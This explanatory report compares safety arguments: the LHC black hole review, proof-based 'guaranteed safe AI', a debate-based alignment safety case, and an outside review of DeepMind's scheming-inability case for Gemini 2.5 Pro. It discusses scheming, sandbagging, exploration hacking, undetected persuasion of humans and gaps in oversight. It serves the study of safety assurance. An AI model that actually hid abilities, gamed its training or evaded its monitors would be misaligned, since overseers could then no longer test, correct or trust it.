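A second argument helps much less if it shares the first one's flaws, as with the two legs of the Sizewell B safety case. Suppose that disaster in the earlier example is possible only if both the original argument and a second one fail, and that the second also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, they add only 1 in 10 billion to the stated risk of 1 in a billion. If one in ten of the first argument's flaws also invalidates the second, they add 1 in 100 million, ten times the stated risk.

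Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for using several arguments, each covering the case where the previous one fails. If black holes do not evaporate, they should keep their charge and stop in the Earth or the Sun. If they somehow lose their charge too, the evidence from white dwarfs applies.

The second argument is unusually well suited to cover a failure of the first. Black holes should evaporate and lose their charge through similar quantum processes, so a mistake in physicists' understanding of one would probably affect the other. If neither process happened, the black holes would stay charged, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun would show that such black holes are harmless.

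Kent warned that the theoretical and astronomical safety arguments about RHIC were not independent, because the astronomical limits also relied on theory. For the LHC, Mangano co-wrote both the black hole paper and the CERN review that relied on it, so the review was not a separate check on his calculations.

Ord and colleagues recommended that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to show the experiment is dangerous while another assesses it objectively. Kent had suggested a similar devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*.

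### How CERN decided

The president of the CERN Council, which represents the member governments, asked for an independent opinion on the safety review. Five physicists examined both the review and Giddings and Mangano's paper, according to the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*. One of them was the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. All 20 members of the Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the Council, then endorsed the conclusion that the LHC was safe, CERN Courier reported.

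The Council met on 19 and 20 June 2008. Its minutes, CERN's *Hundred and Forty-Seventh Session of Council* (2008), record unanimous decisions on the budget, the pension fund and the staff rules on working hours. On the safety of the LHC, they record only that the Council "took note" of the committee's report and agreed to present it at the next day's open session. They do not mention a vote on the risk or a limit on how much would be acceptable.

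In September, CERN (2008) announced that the review had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. CERN's director general, Robert Aymar, said that any suggestion of a risk was "pure fiction". The physics gave him good reason for confidence, but he went further than the evidence allowed. Giddings and Mangano had listed the assumptions that would have to fail before the LHC could be dangerous, and had said which of their astronomical arguments they did not fully trust. CERN could have acknowledged the remaining chance of error and explained why it was worth accepting.

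Ord and colleagues wanted experts from outside physics to study the chance of a flaw in the safety argument and the value of what was at stake, but thought it very likely that the LHC would go ahead without such a study. The LHC began colliding protons in November 2009, and its detectors have found no microscopic black holes. The Earth's survival since then is weaker evidence of safety than it seems because, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out, nobody would be here to record the Earth's destruction.

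## Two proposals for advanced AI, one resting on proof and one on a theorem with stated gaps

Physicists could argue that the Large Hadron Collider was safe by pointing to cosmic rays, which had been causing similar collisions for billions of years. No such record exists for an AI system more capable than any before it, so researchers have looked for arguments that don't need one. One group wants a mathematical guarantee that covers whatever the AI does. Another wants to train AI systems by having them debate each other. It relies on theorems about when honest debaters win, and has published a list of the remaining gaps in its argument.

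### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance about AI that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper proposes surrounding an AI system with three other components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
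- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that the AI or its output meets the specification, according to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

The AI can affect the world only through outputs that the verifier approves. Nobody has to trust the AI or understand how it works inside.

The paper ranks the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

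| Component | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None (0) | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited (3) | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
| Specification | None (0) | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise (3) | A complete account of what people want in every context (7) |
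| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee (0) | Tests that would cover every input if they ran forever (6) | A proof short enough for people to read and check (10) |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 9 verifier gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and that limit is zero if there is a formal proof. But the definition of "guaranteed safe" also accepts an estimate of the limit that improves with more computing time, so a system could qualify without a proof that it is safe.

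### What a safe DNA synthesis machine would need

One of the paper's examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, because some sequences could help someone make a pathogen. How hard it is to guarantee safety depends on what the specification requires.

The simplest specification is that the machine builds only sequences on an approved list. Verified software can check this by comparing strings of letters. The world model has to cover the machine itself, including its valves, its chemicals and the ways someone might tamper with it. The guarantee does not show that the approved sequences are harmless, which depends on the people who wrote the list.

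In Dalrymple and colleagues' much more ambitious example, the system should reject any sequence that could be used to make something harmful to human health and accept those that could do good. The world model then has to describe "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". It would need to predict which proteins a sequence produces, what they do in the body and whether an infection would spread. It would also have to account for what a customer could make by joining several harmless-looking fragments.

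As a compromise, supporters have suggested rejecting any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter a human cell. This test is deliberately cautious and would block some useful gene therapies. It doesn't require predicting the course of a disease, but it covers only one route to harm. For example, it could pass a crop disease or a toxin that acts outside cells.

Any world model may also be slightly wrong. If it fails with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues note, a system that someone has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

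(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the DNA model is wrong about 1 order in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of safety is 90 per cent over 1,000 orders, 37 per cent over 10,000 and almost zero over 100,000. The machine may be safer than this, since many modelling errors are harmless. The paper recommends monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong, keeping a trustworthy backup and, where necessary, approving the system only for limited periods.

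### Objections and replies

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, makes three objections. The first is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. This objection hardly weakens Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, because their verifier can check each output without analysing the model that produced it.

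The second objection is that somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time studying the threats directly. The talk's example is an earlier proposal for DNA machines that prove their products safe for humans, which would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Supporters reply that they had an approved list in mind. This answers the objection for the simplest specification, but not for the broad one in the 2024 paper.

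Other critics cite NASA's Perseverance mission to Mars. Engineers used formal methods to check the landing software, but this check did not cover the landing itself or a faulty transistor in the computer. By one analysis, software accounted for only about a fifth of the risk in past Mars missions. The critics also ask how a buyer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Supporters suggest cryptographic seals and tamper-resistant hardware, which the buyer would then have to trust.

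In reply to the general objection, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include uncertainty, for instance by allowing for a range of human behaviour without predicting what each person will do. This is a good defence of writing assumptions down, but if the range includes everything people might do, the verifier may have to reject nearly every useful action.

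Hatfield-Dodds's third objection is to proposals to build only AI tools that produce verified software, instead of generally capable AI. Such tools would perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and a user could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out its answers.

The main disagreement is about scope. Supporters concede that the approach suits well-understood systems, such as electricity grids, much better than open-ended conversation. Critics reply that the approach is said to matter because of the dangers of general-purpose AI, which operates mostly outside such systems. Both can be right, because securing power stations and DNA synthesis machines would limit the damage a dangerous AI could do, even if nobody could prove anything about the AI.

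### What cheaper proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues hoped AI would take over much of the skilled work of formal verification. By late 2026, AI systems could write computer-checked proofs of research-level mathematics. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, has funded a language for writing world models, but the programme has advanced much faster on proof than on modelling.

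*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this difference. Much of AI's recent progress has come from training on tasks that a computer can check automatically, such as proofs, but a computer can't check whether a specification captures what people mean by "harm".

A developer does not need to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it. Using AI to write proofs could save a lot of work. If AI had written the seL4 proof overnight, the kernel's developers might also have verified the boot code and the handling of caches, though they would still have had to trust the hardware.

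Proofs that take little effort to produce can help with specifications indirectly. Engineers could deliberately break the program, as the IronFleet testers did, but in thousands of ways. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest having AI find cases where two proposed specifications give different answers, so that people can decide which is right. But a more capable AI is also better at finding outputs that satisfy the specification and still do harm, so the specification has to improve as the AI does.

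### A safety case based on debate

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studies how developers could justify using AI systems capable of serious harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out one possible argument in CAE notation. Much of the argument depends on future research.

The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. A second copy of the system answers researchers' questions but cannot run code.

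The argument makes four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play a debate game so well that neither debater could do much better with a different strategy.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the company uses the agent, because training continues.
4. The agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

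For the fourth claim, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and gets 1 per cent wrong, or 10 on average. If sabotage takes 50 bad actions, an average run is safe, but if it takes five, the claim fails. The same average could also come from 99 perfect runs and one in which every action is bad. Buhl and colleagues therefore add a separate check, which requires each finished paper to survive several debates about whether it is true.

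### How debate could reward honesty

Debate is a way to train AI on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Suppose one AI has written a large program and a second says the program contains a bug. The first defends the program by tracing its steps. The second challenges one step, which relies on a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company uses a different version of the library. A person can settle the argument by looking up the version number, without reading the program. The winner receives a reward, which makes the behaviour that led to it more likely in future.

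Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and proved a theorem about it. With perfect play, debate lets a judge with modest computing power settle any problem in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a reasonable amount of memory, though perhaps only after an extremely long time. If a claim is false, at least one of the smaller claims supporting it must be false too. The opponent challenges that one, and the debaters repeat this until the remaining question is simple enough for the judge to settle.

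The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge answers the last question correctly. Real debaters have limited computing power, which leads to the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. But no known method can find the factors in a feasible time, so the honest debater does not know which claim to challenge. If it has to guess among ten equally plausible claims in each of six rounds, it will follow the error to the end only one time in a million. Obfuscated arguments like this one also appeared, unplanned, in experiments with human debaters.

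*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by having the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, though the person judges only a fixed number of them. The honest debater then needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the task. The researchers also checked one of their main theorems in Lean. But the full argument may be far too long to write.

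### Prover and estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate. The prover gives an answer and breaks it into smaller claims, and the estimator only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then chooses a claim for the next round and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the prover gets the direction right, it earns points in proportion to the estimator's error. A human decides the last round.

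If one of ten equally suspicious claims is false, the estimator can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover cannot identify the false claim either, so it cannot gain from the argument's obscurity.

The method works only for arguments that do not depend too heavily on any one claim. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the result, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs 100 claims to be true, a single error can overturn it, and ρ is 100. Many safety cases have this second structure, including the main argument of the debate sketch.

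For an argument with d levels, the theorem has two halves:

- If the prover knows the answers and has a ρ-stable argument, it can expect at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points by being honest, whatever the estimator does.
- Whatever the prover does, some estimator can hold its average score to roughly P(correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹, where P(correct) is how often the prover's answers are right.

A prover that is right 90 per cent of the time can therefore expect only about 90 per cent of the honest score. The second half does not require a stable argument. Without one, an honest prover may lose, which makes the method less useful but doesn't reward false answers.

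The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. With ρ = 4 and five levels, ρᵈ⁺¹ is 4,096. For the theorem to show that the prover is right more than 95 per cent of the time, the knowledge and stability conditions must each fail on no more than about 2.4 questions in a million, and training must come within a similar margin of the best possible play. The estimator may also need computing power that grows as 2³𐞥, where q is the number of claims in each round. This factor is about a billion for ten claims, but it is an upper limit, and a real estimator might need much less.

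The July 2026 version of the paper notes that an earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error and became co-authors. Buhl and colleagues had based their sketch on this protocol before it was published, and their safety case calls for a proof as evidence at exactly this point. A proof assistant could probably have exposed the faulty proof, but it could not have shown that real research questions have stable arguments.

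### What later work has closed

Those three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol, which they describe in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and its opponent either shows that the argument is too sensitive or picks one of them at random, with carefully chosen probabilities. If the prover's original answer is false, each debate has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of exposing it.

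With ρ = 4 and five levels, a single debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching the error. About 3,000 debates give a 95 per cent chance of catching it, by the rule for failure-free tests. Checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgements if each claim rested on 99 others.

Li and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds for every question, while the earlier one held only on average. This could help with the sketch's fourth claim, since a dishonest agent could no longer hide its errors in a few bad runs. Honesty is also the best strategy whatever the other side does, which should make training easier.

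They also prove that any protocol that can only ask for human judgements, without using knowledge of how people reach them, needs a number of judgements that grows in proportion to ρᵈ. The theoretical results therefore cover obfuscated arguments when a stable argument exists, but delicate arguments will still take many human judgements to check in this framework. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) offers an alternative with a single prover, but it also requires the problem to have a special structure.

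### The gaps in the sketch

Buhl and colleagues state many gaps, and leave two evidence boxes in their diagram deliberately blank. The main ones are these:

| Gap | Kind | What the sketch offers |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that the agent did not avoid winning strategies to stop training from reinforcing them ("exploration hacking") | Open step | A list of ideas |
| Showing that training reaches the best strategies | Open step | A result for much simpler games |
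| Showing that small errors do not change the answers to relevant questions | Open step | A blank evidence box |
| Getting from honest answers to safe actions | Open step | A plan for research |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Assumption about the world | Proposed trials |
| The agent cannot manipulate its own training | Assumption about the world | A restriction to slightly superhuman systems |
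| The agent cannot coordinate its actions across separate runs | Assumption about the world | Resetting the data centre |
| Arguments about the second copy, malicious code and escape | Unfinished work | An expectation that similar arguments would work |
| Experiments with longer and more realistic debates | Unfinished work | A plan for research |

Exploration hacking is the most serious gap because the theorems only describe what happens if the debaters play well. An agent that expects training to remove its dishonest habits might deliberately avoid discovering better strategies. Its score would then level off, just as it would if training had succeeded. One proposed test is to keep training the opponent and see whether the agent's score drops. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes the related point that theories of how to supervise advanced AI should put learning at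 the centre.

Experiments on debate have produced mixed results. When the sketch appeared, they had found that debate helped judges mainly if the debaters had information the judges lacked. The sketch relies on an AI that imitates human judges, so it matters whether AI judges benefit too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that they can. But according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped people revise mistaken beliefs and did not help weaker AI models do so. The two experiments measured different things, so their results do not directly contradict each other. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debate makes AI systems less likely to exploit faults in an AI judge's scoring. These results bear on whether debate is useful, but none shows that an agent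 has reached the best strategies.

The step from honesty to safety also remains unproven. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules and answer honestly while disclosing information it should withhold.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that safety cases for AI alignment have drifted away from established engineering practice. They tend to justify a finished system, while engineers in other industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to most safety cases, since the sketch specifies the training, the data centre and the checks before anyone has built the agent. But it works through only one hazard in detail, research sabotage.

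### Could either support a deployment?

In Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, most of the uncertainty is about the world model and the specification rather than the AI. Their approach can tolerate an AI with bad intentions, but somebody has to define harm in advance. Debate needs no formal definition of good research, because people judge the final questions. However, it needs evidence about what training has done to the AI and confidence that the AI cannot systematically fool its judges.

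The first approach can support narrow deployments today. A company could sell a DNA synthesizer with software formally verified to accept only approved sequences, if it claimed no more than that and protected the machine against tampering. The approach could not support releasing a general-purpose chatbot, since nobody has a formal specification of harmful advice or a world model that predicts what millions of users will do with the chatbot.

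The debate argument cannot yet support the deployment it describes. Buhl and colleagues write that it "is not strong with current techniques". A company could still use debate as one safeguard among several, but it could not cite the theorems as its reason for trusting the agent. The Canadian nuclear regulator was able to license Darlington and require new software later because engineers knew how to write it. A similar condition would not work here because nobody knows how to rule out exploration hacking.

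The two approaches could also work together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring a Lean proof for each mathematical claim in a debate and leaving less precise claims to the debaters. This would suit both methods, since mathematical proofs are the kind of delicate argument that debate handles badly.

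## Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its outside review

The debate sketch is a safety case for an AI agent that nobody has built. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one for an existing model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* and released the tests they had used. Eleven months later, an outside team examined the safety case by the standards of older safety-critical industries. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

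### Why DeepMind's team thought the model was safe

The danger in question is scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. It is very hard to show that a model has no such aims. Phuong and colleagues argued instead that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm even if it had them:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
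2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Stealth is the ability to pursue a hidden aim without raising suspicion. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use facts about itself and its surroundings.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the hard part is showing that the premises are true. DeepMind's team supported the first premise by comparing AI models with employees and citing other researchers. They relied on 16 tests for the second.

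Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives results for a preview version from March 2025. Testers gave the model 50 attempts at each test. It never succeeded at eight of the 11 tests of situational awareness, and its best score on the others was 42 per cent. It rarely succeeded at three of the five stealth tests, but at the other two it succeeded about 44 and 35 per cent of the time, which was similar to human performance. The evidence that the model lacks these abilities is therefore stronger for situational awareness than for stealth. Google concluded that the model had not reached either of the danger levels for deceptive behaviour in its safety framework.

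Phuong and colleagues acknowledged many defeaters. The table groups the ten that Barrett and colleagues credit to them.

| Defeater | Kind of gap |
|---|---|
| A model may need less stealth than a person because it works faster, has more opportunities to do harm or has some other superhuman skill | Open step |
| Companies may oversee AI less closely than staff, because it produces so much code or because oversight costs money | Assumption about the world |
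| The tests may be too hard or too specific | Unfinished work, partly an open step |
| The model may have done badly because it lacked good tools, knew it was in a test or failed on purpose ("sandbagging") | Open step, partly unfinished work |
| The human scores came from very few people and varied a lot | Unfinished work |

DeepMind's team considered these defeaters important but expected the safety case to hold for the near future. The team extended it to the model's immediate successors for four months.

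### How Assurance 2.0 judges an argument

The reviewers used Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, which requires the justification for deploying a system to be indefeasible. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) takes this standard from the philosophical study of knowledge. A justification is indefeasible when a thorough search for objections has left no credible doubt that would change the decision.

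This standard is weaker than proof because *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) allows residual doubts that people have examined and consciously accepted, provided the doubts are small in total. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) sorts them into three levels. Significant doubts are too risky to accept. Minor doubts are acceptable individually but can add up, so ten might be tolerable and 100 might not. Negligible doubts do little harm even in large numbers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds a category for doubts about a system's surroundings, which its developer cannot control but can monitor after deployment.

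Evidence has to do more than fit a claim. It should be much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Confirmation measures express this as a number, and one of the simplest is the likelihood ratio, whose logarithm the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing used during the Second World War:

P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)

Suppose a model's failure on a test is offered as evidence that it lacks some ability. If models without the ability fail 95 per cent of the time and models with it fail 10 per cent of the time, the ratio is 9.5. An assessor who started with even odds should now be about 90 per cent confident that the model lacks the ability. But if the test is so hard that models with the ability also fail 95 per cent of the time, the ratio is 1 and the result should not change the assessor's confidence.

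Running several similar tests adds little evidence beyond what one of them provides. If a model fails 11 independent tests and each failure doubles the odds that it lacks the ability, the odds rise by a factor of 2,048. If the 11 are variants of just three tests, the odds rise by a factor of only 8.

Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend writing a counter-case, an argument against the safety claim, and perhaps having a separate team write it. One strong objection is enough for a counter-case to succeed, because the safety case has to withstand every objection.

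### What the reviewers found

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had experience in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Phuong clarified the main claim before they started, and DeepMind could comment on a draft, but the two sides had little other contact. METR, an AI evaluation group, worked more closely with Anthropic when it reviewed that company's risk reports.

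The reviewers found the main claim too broad because it covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, while the supporting argument addressed only scheming. The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The case was for "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by any of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

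It was also unclear what system the case described. The reviewers represented a typical deployment as 11 components, including the AI model, its memory and tools, the software that monitors it and the people who check its work. DeepMind had tested only the AI model. The other components matter because they can make up for what the model lacks. For example, an employee might tell the model facts that the tests required it to work out. The reviewers decided that the case needed the most rigorous kind of evidence because the possible harm was severe, many people might be exposed to it, and control was uncertain.

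To check the logic, two reviewers each took one branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work. Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters, including the ten that DeepMind's team had already noted. They also object that the case relies on the model lacking at least one of the two abilities, and recommend arguing that it lacks both. This is more an objection to the first premise, that severe harm requires both abilities, than to the logic, because if that premise is true, lacking one ability is enough.

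The reviewers found little evidence for the premise that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Phuong and colleagues cited "threat modelling and examples" for it, but the paper contains only a short paragraph asserting it. The reviewers offered counterexamples that required no unusual stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, which cost the firm over $460 million.

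Two members of the team then rated the tests in categories from strong support to evidence against, because they thought exact likelihoods would be too subjective.

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming would need | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
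| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

The evidence moderately supports narrow claims about what the model did in the tests and weakly supports the claims that matter in deployment. In nine of the 11 awareness tests, the model has to notice that a settings file is preventing it from finishing a task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, they thought two gave meaningful support, one added little and two were weak evidence against the claim. The two members found the exercise valuable for examining the evidence, though its results were not directly useful.

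The reviewers could not accept DeepMind's defeaters as residual doubts, because nobody had estimated the risks or explained why they were acceptable. Even rough estimates would have helped. If someone has a 10 per cent doubt about the first premise and a 5 per cent doubt about the second, the doubts add up to at most a 15 per cent chance that the conclusion is false, and a manager could then ask whether that is low enough.

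Finally, the reviewers developed three counter-cases. In these, they argue that DeepMind's team had not ruled out severe harm from Gemini 2.5 Pro, not that the model will cause it.

- *The tests cannot support the claim.* They measure what a model does in a few tasks, while the claim is about what it is able to do. DeepMind's team did not rule out sandbagging or explain why tests of behaviour were enough on their own.
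- *Human oversight may not work as assumed.* People get tired, trust machines too much and cannot read everything an AI writes. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection.
- *Testing a product is not enough.* Other industries also examine how a company controls changes, protects its test software, trains its staff and responds to warnings.

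Google ran the stealth and awareness tests on the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the conclusion in its technical report covers versions up to June.

### Comparing AI models with employees

DeepMind's first premise depends on an analogy. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so an AI model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do such harm.

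The reviewers question whether this is true of employees, but their two main counterexamples are weaker than they look. Knight Capital lost less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and nobody at either company was trying to do harm. Still, a check that misses an honest mistake may also miss deliberate harm. The reviewers briefly mention a better example, the French bank Société Générale, where a trader hid unauthorised deals that cost it almost €5 billion in 2008.

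Another critical question is whether AI models resemble employees in the ways that matter. DeepMind's team had already noted differences in speed and in opportunities to do harm. The reviewers add that many copies of one model can share the same fault. A misaligned model working among copies of itself may lack the honest colleagues that a dishonest employee usually has. Some differences favour DeepMind, because a company can record everything a model does and give it the same test 50 times.

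The analogy also depends on the company overseeing AI at least as closely as it oversees staff. This is the easiest part to repair. DeepMind could state which teams use the model, what it has access to and who checks its work, and then measure how well those checks perform under realistic conditions. Without that information, the analogy is a reasonable starting point for research, but it cannot show how much stealth a model would need.

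### What the cited experts wrote

Phuong and colleagues gave "expert consensus" as their evidence that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. They cited a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra and a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues. Cotra and Ngo are AI safety researchers, so their expertise is relevant, but the more important critical question is whether they made this claim.

According to Barrett and colleagues, Cotra's report supports the view that deliberate scheming takes some awareness, but it does not specify how much. Ngo and colleagues describe AI failures that require no awareness, such as earning rewards without doing the intended task. DeepMind's team cited the point about scheming but left out the failures that require no awareness.

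Reviewers should also ask whether other experts agree, and two works are too few to show a consensus. Phuong and colleagues cited three more on how much awareness is necessary. Two show that researchers can measure awareness and that it tends to increase with a model's size, but neither identifies a dangerous level. The third comes closer to identifying one, but it is an earlier paper by Phuong and other DeepMind researchers, so it is not independent support.

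The experts' opinions are based mainly on theory, since nobody had observed a model causing severe harm through scheming. Theory is enough to support the modest claim that a model cannot deliberately deceive overseers it does not know it has, but it does not justify treating "basic" awareness, which DeepMind's team never defined precisely, as the point where severe harm becomes possible.

### From failed tests to inability

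The second premise relies on an argument from ignorance: if the model had the ability, it would have passed the tests, and it did not pass them. The main critical question is how likely the tests were to reveal the ability.

By the rule for failure-free tests, a model that never succeeds in 50 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 6 per cent. At that rate it would succeed about 60 times in 1,000 attempts, and a large company might use it far more than 1,000 times.

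A reviewer also has to ask whether the model was trying to pass the test. In the earlier example, models with the ability failed only 10 per cent of the time. Suppose half of them would hide the ability by always failing on purpose. The overall failure rate for models with the ability rises to 55 per cent, the likelihood ratio falls from 9.5 to 1.7, and the assessor's confidence falls from about 90 per cent to 63. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, because however many the model fails, the ratio cannot rise above 2, or the assessor's confidence above 67 per cent.

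There is no evidence that half is a realistic figure. Google's testers also saw signs that Gemini 2.5 Pro was genuinely confused, because it often failed to reason through its situation or find a credible strategy. To fail on purpose, it would probably have had to fake that confusion too, which makes sandbagging less likely. The reviewers could have given more weight to this evidence, which is of a different kind from a test score.

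Sandbagging would also undermine the most attractive feature of DeepMind's argument, which is that the model only has to lack one of two abilities. If the stealth tests are misleading, the awareness tests might still support the conclusion, but a model that fails on purpose could invalidate both sets of tests.

### Was the review too strict?

The reviewers could not find out whether DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to deploy the model, but they judged it as if it had, and they set out to show that the model was unsafe. The company's summary document for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but its safety framework of September 2025 calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. If the case was only research, it is unfair to criticise it for lacking a hazard log or a formal target for risk. The objections to the tests matter either way, because Google relied on the tests when it concluded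 that the model had not reached its danger levels.

The reviewers make some demands that no developer can meet. They list the lack of "a proof for lack of sandbagging" as a gap, but nobody knows how to produce one. They also note that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of about 1 in a billion. Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot establish such a low probability even for conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves warn that it may not be feasible to find reasons to trust a machine-learning system after it has been built, because it lacks the kind of design that could provide them.

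Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind, so their standard cannot show that DeepMind did worse than its competitors. They also praise the company for explaining its argument more clearly than most developers do. But by their standard, the conclusion that the model "could not cause severe harm" was too strong. The evidence supports only the much weaker claim that one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely displayed most of the tested behaviours.

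The review also came too late to affect the model's release. DeepMind's team had extended their case to new models for only four months, but the review took almost a year to appear. Six people working full time could have done the same work in about three weeks.

### Safety arguments that cover more than tests

The third counter-case resembles Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan's complaint in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases tend to justify a finished system. They compare this with aircraft engines, which engineers trust because the designers worked to reduce the risk of failure at every stage. Bird-strike tests are only one part of the argument that an engine is safe. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what a company already believes.

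They want developers to eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the rest. A risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. DeepMind needed a risk owner to make that decision about its ten defeaters. Their example is a GSN argument covering deceptive AI and help with making weapons of mass destruction, with evidence from development, deployment and later monitoring. They took that evidence from published research on various models, so the example shows how to organise a safety case, not that any particular model is safe. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also favours assessing the whole system.

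Even a good safety case is little use if the person making the decision does not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, think this lack of understanding is becoming more likely as companies hurry and use AI to write their documents. They propose that decision makers write down what they understand and what they do not, and record whether the decision depends on each gap. A manager may not need to know how a test works if only the result matters. If the decision does depend on the missing knowledge, the manager has to acquire it, justify relying on someone who has it, or refuse to decide.

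The method also involves judging which simplifications are "true enough" for the decision. DeepMind's argument, for example, treats situational awareness as something a model either has or lacks, although it comes in degrees. This simplification is harmless for a model with almost no awareness but misleading for one near the threshold.

The researchers started from DeepMind's safety case and tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. They wrote questions to test a manager's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

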